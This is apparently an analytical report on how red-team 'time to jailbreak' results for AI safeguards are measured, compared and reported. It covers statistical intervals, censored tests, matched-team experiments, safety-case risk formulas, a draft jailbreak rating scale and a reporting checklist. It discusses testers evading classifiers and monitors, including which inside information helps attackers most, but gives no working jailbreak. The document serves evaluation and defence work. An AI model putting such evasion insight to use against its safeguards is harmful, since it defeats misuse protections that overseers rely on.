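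Failure to find a jailbreak is stronger evidence that none exists when the testers were more likely to find one if it did. Suppose a team would find an existing universal jailbreak 30% of the time without inside access and 80% of the time with it. AISI had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025, so it is reasonable to start out 95% confident that a new system has one too. If the team without access finds nothing, that confidence should fall only to 93%. If the team with access finds nothing, it should fall to 79%, which means a universal jailbreak probably still exists.

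The 80% is a guess, and a team's chance of success depends on its skill and time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and the research organisation Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues think outside testers with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses. AISI has found less obvious ones in OpenAI's safeguards, probably because it had already spent more than a year on them.

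When the same team attacks and the same company repairs, however, the safeguards may become good at stopping that team's style of attack in particular. A failed attack by a team the developer knows well is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguards work than the same failure by an equally skilled newcomer. Clymer and colleagues guard against this by having the developer learn from the testers' attempts only through its normal patching process, and not train on everything the testers send. In 2024, AISI asked companies to guarantee that they would not log its tests, to protect the tests' integrity. That is hard to combine with a close partnership in which the testers explain each jailbreak so that the company can fix it.

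In the tests of GPT-6 Astra, the private testers with grey-box access found no qualifying jailbreak, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks. It isn't clear whether access, time or the definition of success explains the difference.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly cautions that red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources, and that finding no risk doesn't mean the risk is low. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third parties' access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to querying the model through an API. A developer's claim that external experts found no universal jailbreak is therefore weak unless the developer also says what access those experts had.

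### An experiment with matched teams

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that inside access helped testers find weaknesses, but neither said how much time it saved. Casper and colleagues based their case largely on earlier research into attack algorithms, and Charnock and colleagues drew on existing studies and discussions with experts. Neither team timed comparable groups with and without access. Comparing AISI's and FAR.AI's results for Sol can't isolate the effect of access, because the two tests differed in too many other ways.

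An experiment could directly measure the effect of inside access. A developer would freeze one version of its system and recruit teams with similar experience that had never attacked that system. It would randomly assign each team ordinary or inside access, and give all of them the same requests, success criterion and time limit. The developer would patch nothing until every team had finished, and would then run each successful jailbreak from ordinary accounts with enforcement on.

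The main difficulty is finding enough teams. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a red team's composition, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's tools can all change the outcome. The experiment can hold most of these fixed, but it can't remove differences in talent and luck. Suppose equally experienced teams' times typically vary by a factor of three in either direction. The experiment would then need roughly eight teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fivefold effect at the usual 5% significance level, and about 40 in each group for a twofold effect. There may not be 80 teams in the world that can jailbreak the best-defended models.

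The developer could use fewer teams by having each one attack two different systems, one with inside access and one without, in random order. Comparing each team's two results removes much of the effect of differences in skill between teams. No team should attack the same system twice, because what it learned the first time would help it the second. Either the two systems would have to be about equally hard to break, or half the teams would need inside access to one system and half to the other.

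Automated attackers would be cheaper than human testers. A developer could run the same attack program hundreds of times with live labels and hundreds of times without them, then repeat this for scores, policy text and the monitor's reasoning to see which kind of information helps the program most. The result would not reliably measure how much the information helps human testers, because people may use it differently. A specialist, for example, can read one explanation from the monitor and see a general weakness. The result could still help a developer decide which combinations of access to test with people.

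OpenAI has a good reason to pay for the experiment, which could show that its safeguards are much better than AISI's published result suggests. If inside access makes testers a hundred times as fast, what AISI did "within hours" could take an equally skilled outsider months. If access makes them only twice as fast, OpenAI's qualification about AISI's results for Sol hardly matters.

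## How to report time to jailbreak

Two jailbreak times can be compared fairly only if testers measured them in the same way. Published times often come without a rule for what counts as working time or as success. Nearly all are also single measurements, so chance could have affected them far more than their apparent precision suggests.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Suppose a tester spends half an hour reading the developer's documents, an hour setting up software, four hours attacking the system and 90 minutes confirming that the jailbreak works on fresh requests. The time to jailbreak could be seven hours, or four if only the attacks count. A sensible rule is to start the clock when testers first receive the system or any material about it, and stop it when they submit a jailbreak that later passes the full test. Here, that gives five and a half hours. It is best to record confirmation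 time separately, because it depends on how many requests the graders check.

The rules for submitting answers also affect time to jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues describe three options. The most realistic is to hide the correct answers from testers and penalise each wrong submission heavily, because a novice who acted on wrong instructions would also lose time. Testers could instead submit without penalty but only at intervals, such as once every five minutes, which stops them from guessing their way past the grader. The easiest option for testers is to be given the correct answers in advance. Two institutes that chose different options could get quite different times for the same safeguards.

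Person-hours add up everyone's work, while calendar time is how long the test took from start to finish. If three testers work independently, each with a constant chance of success per hour and an average time to success of 18 hours, the first success comes after six hours on average. By then the three have spent 18 person-hours, so a report that gives only the six hours of calendar time understates the work by two-thirds.

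Preparation time is harder to count. A team might spend 300 hours building software and then use it on ten systems, spending six hours on each. Spreading the preparation over all ten gives 36 hours per system, but an outsider who had to build the same software to break just one system would need 306 hours. No single total suits every purpose, so the report should give preparation time separately. It should also state whether the testers had attacked earlier versions of the system and whether they started from a public jailbreak, as AISI did with Model A.

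Reports should also list computing time separately. A tester who starts an automated search in the evening and reads the results the next morning may have spent one person-hour, 14 calendar hours and 2,000 GPU-hours. No fixed rate converts one of these into another, because some attackers have plenty of computing and little skill, and others have the reverse. Reports should list queries to the target separately too, since each query gives the developer another chance to notice the attack.

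### What counts as success

Success criteria can differ even within one publication. For Models A and B, the AI Security Institute timed how long an expert needed to get a high rate of compliance. In its comparisons between providers, request categories and kinds of access, it timed how long experts needed to get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A jailbreak that produces confident but wrong answers could meet the compliance criterion but not the accuracy criterion.

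Clymer and colleagues set a higher standard, defining a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as it would with unrestricted access. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex worked on 77.8% of requests, so it would not qualify. A usable criterion has to specify the share of requests that must succeed, the number of tries allowed for each, and how good an answer must be. The requests should also be ones the testers didn't use to develop the jailbreak.

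The choice of requests matters most in categories with many routes to harm, such as hacking, because no list can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. If testers can't get the model to help even with those, they probably can't get it to help with the rest of the category.

A single time also doesn't show what an attacker gets before finding a universal jailbreak. Two systems might each take six hours to jailbreak universally. If testers could extract no prohibited answers from the first system before then, but one every 15 minutes from the second, an attacker would have 20 answers from the second system after five hours and none from the first.

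Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting a curve for each tester of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. They grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Readers can then use the same curve to find the time for a looser or stricter criterion. The grades also show how much of the model's ability the jailbreak preserves, at least for answering questions. For long agentic tasks, testers need a separate comparison with the unprotected model, like OpenAI's on CyberGym.

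### How much a single time can show

The three calculations in this table are the author's own. They assume that testers have the same chance of success in every hour, however long they have already worked. The times then follow an exponential distribution, which is very spread out. If the mean is six hours, one test in 20 ends within about 18 minutes, and one in 20 lasts more than 18 hours.

| Observation | What is estimated | Formula | Result at 95% confidence |
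|---|---|---|---|
| One success, after *t* = 6 hours | Mean time | 2*t*/χ²₀.₉₇₅ to 2*t*/χ²₀.₀₂₅ | 1.6 to 237 hours |
| One success after 10 minutes, another after 7 hours on a different system (*R* = 42) | Ratio of the two mean times | *R*/*F*₀.₉₇₅ to *R* × *F*₀.₉₇₅ | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| No success in *H* = 3,000 hours | Mean time | *H*/ln 20, or roughly *H*/3 | At least 1,000 hours |

The first formula works because twice the observed time, divided by the true mean, follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. In that distribution, 95% of values fall between 0.0506 and 7.38. AISI needed six hours for GPT-5.5, so dividing twice that time, 12 hours, by each of these numbers gives the ends of the interval. The result is compatible with a mean anywhere from under two hours to nearly six 40-hour weeks.

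More tests narrow the interval considerably. For *k* successes in *S* total hours, the formula uses 2*S* instead of 2*t*, and the chi-squared distribution has 2*k* degrees of freedom. If five equally skilled teams averaged six hours, the interval would run from about 3 to 18 hours.

The relevant distribution for the ratio between two systems is *F* with two and two degrees of freedom, and its upper 2.5% point is 39. Dividing and multiplying 42 by 39 gives the interval in the table. The interval barely excludes 1, the ratio for two systems that are equally hard to break.

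Even that assumes nobody picked the two systems because their times were so different. If testers measured one time for each of ten equally strong systems, the slowest time would be more than 42 times the fastest in about 48% of cases. AISI didn't explain how it chose Models A and B, so the ratio alone is weak evidence of a difference in strength. The better evidence is that a public jailbreak worked on Model A, while Model B required a new one.

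The last formula is a version of the rule of three. If the mean is *m* hours, the chance of finding nothing in *H* hours is e^(−*H*/*m*). This equals 5% when *m* is *H*/ln 20, or about *H*/3, since ln 20 is almost exactly 3. Three thousand hours is slightly less than the low end of Anthropic's estimate of the hours its volunteers spent, and none of them met the company's full criterion. The calculation gives only a lower bound. The true mean may be infinite, because the system may have no jailbreak that meets the criterion.

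### Why the chance of success isn't constant

Testers learn as they work. Someone new to a system may have almost no chance of success in the first hour and a much better one in the thirtieth, after finding out what the classifier blocks. Suppose newcomers need 40 hours of practice before they have any real chance. One newcomer who works for 60 hours might then succeed, while 100 newcomers who work for 30 hours each will probably find nothing, despite spending 3,000 hours in total.

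Differences in skill cause a similar problem. Suppose five of those 100 people are specialists and the other 95 would never succeed. The specialists worked only 150 of the 3,000 hours, so for them the rule of three gives a lower bound of 50 hours rather than 1,000. A report should at least say how many hours the most experienced testers worked and how long the longest individual effort lasted.

For example, OpenAI's outside testers averaged 229 hours per complete jailbreak before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, with a 95% interval of roughly 105 to 624 hours. AISI's ten hours is far below that interval, but AISI may have used an easier criterion. The interval also describes a pool of groups with very different skills rather than one expert team.

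The chance of success can also fall over time. A team may try its best ideas early and have few left by its hundredth hour, so a second hundred hours without success adds less evidence than the first. Testers who start with a public jailbreak that still works, as with Model A, aren't searching for one, so an exponential distribution fits their times poorly.

The rule of three suits FAR.AI's random search much better, because earlier draws didn't change the chance that the next combination would work. None of the 1,000 random combinations passed FAR.AI's test against GPT-5.6 Sol, so, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of the possible combinations would have passed. This limit doesn't apply to attacks outside FAR.AI's list.

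### Tests that end without a jailbreak

Suppose four equally skilled teams attack the same version of a system, with a limit of 40 person-hours each. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 29 person-hours, while the fourth finds nothing. Leaving out the fourth team gives a mean of about 17 person-hours (50/3). Counting it as a success at 40 person-hours gives 22.5 (90/4). Both figures are too low, because the fourth team would have needed more than 40 person-hours.

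If the chance of success per hour is constant, the right estimate of the mean time to jailbreak is the total testing time divided by the number of successes, or 90/3 = 30 hours. An approximate 95% interval, based on the chi-squared distribution, runs from 10 to 145 hours. The upper end uses six degrees of freedom, two for each success. The lower end uses eight, because the test stopped at a time limit and another success might have been about to happen.

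A survival curve shows the share of teams that still have no jailbreak as time passes, without assuming that their chance of finding one stays constant. Here the share is 75% after 6 hours, 50% after 15 and 25% after 29. The median is 15 hours, whether the fourth team would have needed 41 hours or 4,000. If teams stop at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard tool in medical statistics, counts each team only for as long as it was working.

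These methods give fair results only if a team's reason for stopping is unrelated to its progress. A time limit set in advance meets this condition. If teams give up when they get stuck, the calculation treats them as if they were as likely to succeed as the teams that continued, and the estimated time to jailbreak comes out too low. If the model is patched during a test, the hours spent on the old version become a censored result, and the clock restarts for the new version.

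The wording of a censored result should leave open whether a jailbreak exists. For example, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* qualifies its lower bound on cost with "If one exists". The full *AI Security Leaderboard* marks such costs with a ">" sign and explains that an attacker might have to spend an unbounded amount more. "No universal jailbreak found in 40 person-hours" is also accurate, but "Resists jailbreaks for 40 hours" is not, because it suggests that the next team would also need at least that long.

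Institutes can also fix the amount of effort and report how often attacks succeed. Gray Swan's tracker does this for agent hijacking. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica. An institute could likewise report that three of four teams succeeded within 40 hours. Such figures are easy to compare, but they can't distinguish between two systems that both resist every attack within the limit.

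### From hours to a risk estimate

Whether six hours to jailbreak is good or bad depends on what the safeguards are for. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a five-step method for judging this. Developers should first state what their safeguards must achieve, ideally including which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about those attackers. They then describe the safeguards they plan to use, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Times to jailbreak are part of that evidence. Third parties should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

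AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the paper by Clymer and colleagues, whose structured argument, or safety case, connects such evidence to a decision. Their threat is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They calculate the yearly risk as

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

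Here *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* the expected damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Experts estimate most of these inputs, partly from capability evaluations. The developer then compares the risk with the protected model to the risk with no AI at all, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the case with no AI uses the success curve of the unprotected model. This looks like a misprint, since safeguards that only delay people could then never leave any uplift.)

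In the calculation, safeguards add the time an attacker spends evading them. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 100 people start a project that takes 20 days with an unprotected model and 100 days without AI. Every 30 days, half of those still working give up, and everyone who lasts long enough succeeds.

| Situation | Days needed | People who succeed | Extra successes due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
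| No AI | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| AI without safeguards | 20 | 63 | 53 |
| Safeguards that take one day to evade | 21 | 62 | 52 |
| Safeguards that take 40 days to evade | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Safeguards that take 80 days to evade | 100 | 10 | 0 |

If novices could develop a jailbreak as quickly as AISI's experts, the difference between ten minutes and seven hours would hardly affect the outcome of a project of this length. It would matter if the corresponding times for a novice were, say, one day and 40 days, but nobody has measured how long a novice would need.

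Clymer and colleagues deal with this by using testers more skilled than the novices, so that any error makes the estimated risk too high. This works only if the testers try hard. In their example, the developer pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk, drops those who do much worse than the rest, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company. A developer following this approach should also treat a single result cautiously, for example by using the 1.6 hours at the bottom of the interval instead of the observed six.

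A safety case can therefore use a time that is probably too short for a novice, but a comparison between two systems can use such times only if both systems' times are too short by the same factor.

The model makes an important simplification by assuming that AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. For example, fear of a police report might make someone give up on the first day, but counting hours doesn't capture this effect. The assumption that attackers would make the same requests in the same order is also doubtful, because real attackers might change their plans to avoid whatever the safeguards block best.

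### The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale

Hours measure the search for a jailbreak but not how much harm the result could do. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks, is mainly about the harm. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, the ends of the scales have roughly these meanings:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
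| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools or models offer | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort, and it automates the task |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

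Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. The forum adds the results to get a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets both an upper and a lower limit on the rating, so a jailbreak that adds no capability can't rate highly just because it is easy to find.

Anthropic's July draft has similar scores, but SecurityBrief UK reports that the total is a minimum, and raters can move a jailbreak into a higher category if the formula seems to understate the danger. The draft defines discoverability by whether the jailbreak is already public, testers can find it with standard effort, or finding it takes specialist work, without giving a number of hours for any level.

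The forum's scale also measures how easily a jailbreak can be deployed and how much it adds to what attackers can already get, which time to jailbreak doesn't show. A jailbreak that took six hours to find may need an expert at the keyboard for every task, or it may work for anyone who pastes it in. As models improve, other tools can catch up, so a jailbreak's capability gain can fall from 3 to 0 over a few years even if nobody fixes it.

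The score for ease of discovery is a poor substitute for time to jailbreak. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol might score 0 because the testers had special access, but a jailbreak would score 0 whether it took such testers three hours or three months. The score also depends on whether a jailbreak *needs* special access, which is unknown if only people with that access looked for it. The score could quickly rise from 0 to 3 if somebody published the prompt.

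According to Business Standard's *Explained*, the framework is for assessing successful jailbreaks, so it can't score a test that found none, and it rates individual jailbreaks rather than systems. None of the four scores covers how likely the developer is to ban the attacker or how quickly it can patch the flaw. The framework also excludes biological misuse. An institute could sensibly publish the forum's scores for each jailbreak next to the hours spent on the whole test, including those of teams that failed.

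### A reporting checklist

Researchers have proposed reporting standards for related tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in developers' model reports, starting with chemistry and biology. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, calls for standard reporting of how easily people can bypass safeguards and how well the model performs when they do. It also asks for separate results for each major way the developer offers the model, and for the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests. That rate belongs next to any jailbreak time, because a developer can lengthen the time by blocking almost everything.

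A complete report of a time to jailbreak would state:

1. the exact version, which safeguards were on, and how often they blocked legitimate requests
2. what the testers could see or switch off that an ordinary user can't
3. how many testers there were, their experience and how the institute paid them
4. when the clock started and stopped, and any time limit
5. person-hours and calendar time for each team
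6. preparation, including software, public jailbreaks and earlier work on the same safeguards
7. queries and computing
8. the number and source of the requests, the tries allowed, and the share and quality of answers that counted as success
9. how much of the model's ability remained with the jailbreak
10. every team's result, including failures and why they stopped, with an interval and its assumptions
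11. whether the developer would have flagged or banned the testers
12. what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone outside the company retested it.

None of this requires the institute to describe the jailbreak. A statement about an invented Model X could read:

> From 9 to 20 February, four teams of two specialists attacked a frozen release candidate of Model X with all safeguards on, except that the developer did not ban their accounts. In a separate test, this version blocked 1.2% of legitimate cyber requests. The teams saw live classifier labels but not the monitor's reasoning or the policy text. All the testers had at least two years' experience, and none had attacked this developer's safeguards before. They brought existing software and a list of public jailbreaks, and received a wage plus a bonus for success. Each team had up to 40 person-hours, counted from first access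 until it submitted a jailbreak that passed. To pass, a jailbreak had to work on at least 45 of 60 cyber requests written by the institute and new to the team, within three tries each. Each answer had to be at least 80% as useful as the unprotected model's. Three teams succeeded, after 6, 15 and 29 person-hours, on their first, second and fourth working days. The fourth team reached the limit on its fifth day without finding a jailbreak. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the estimated mean time to jailbreak is 30 person-hours, with an approximate 95% interval of 10 to 145. Each team sent between 2,000 and 9,000 queries and used no other significant computing. With the most effective jailbreak, the model completed 70% of a hacking benchmark, compared with 74% without safeguards. The developer's normal rules would have banned every team at least once before it finished. The developer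 has since retrained the classifier, and the institute confirmed that the three jailbreaks no longer work on the released version. It has not searched for new ones, so these times apply only to the release candidate.
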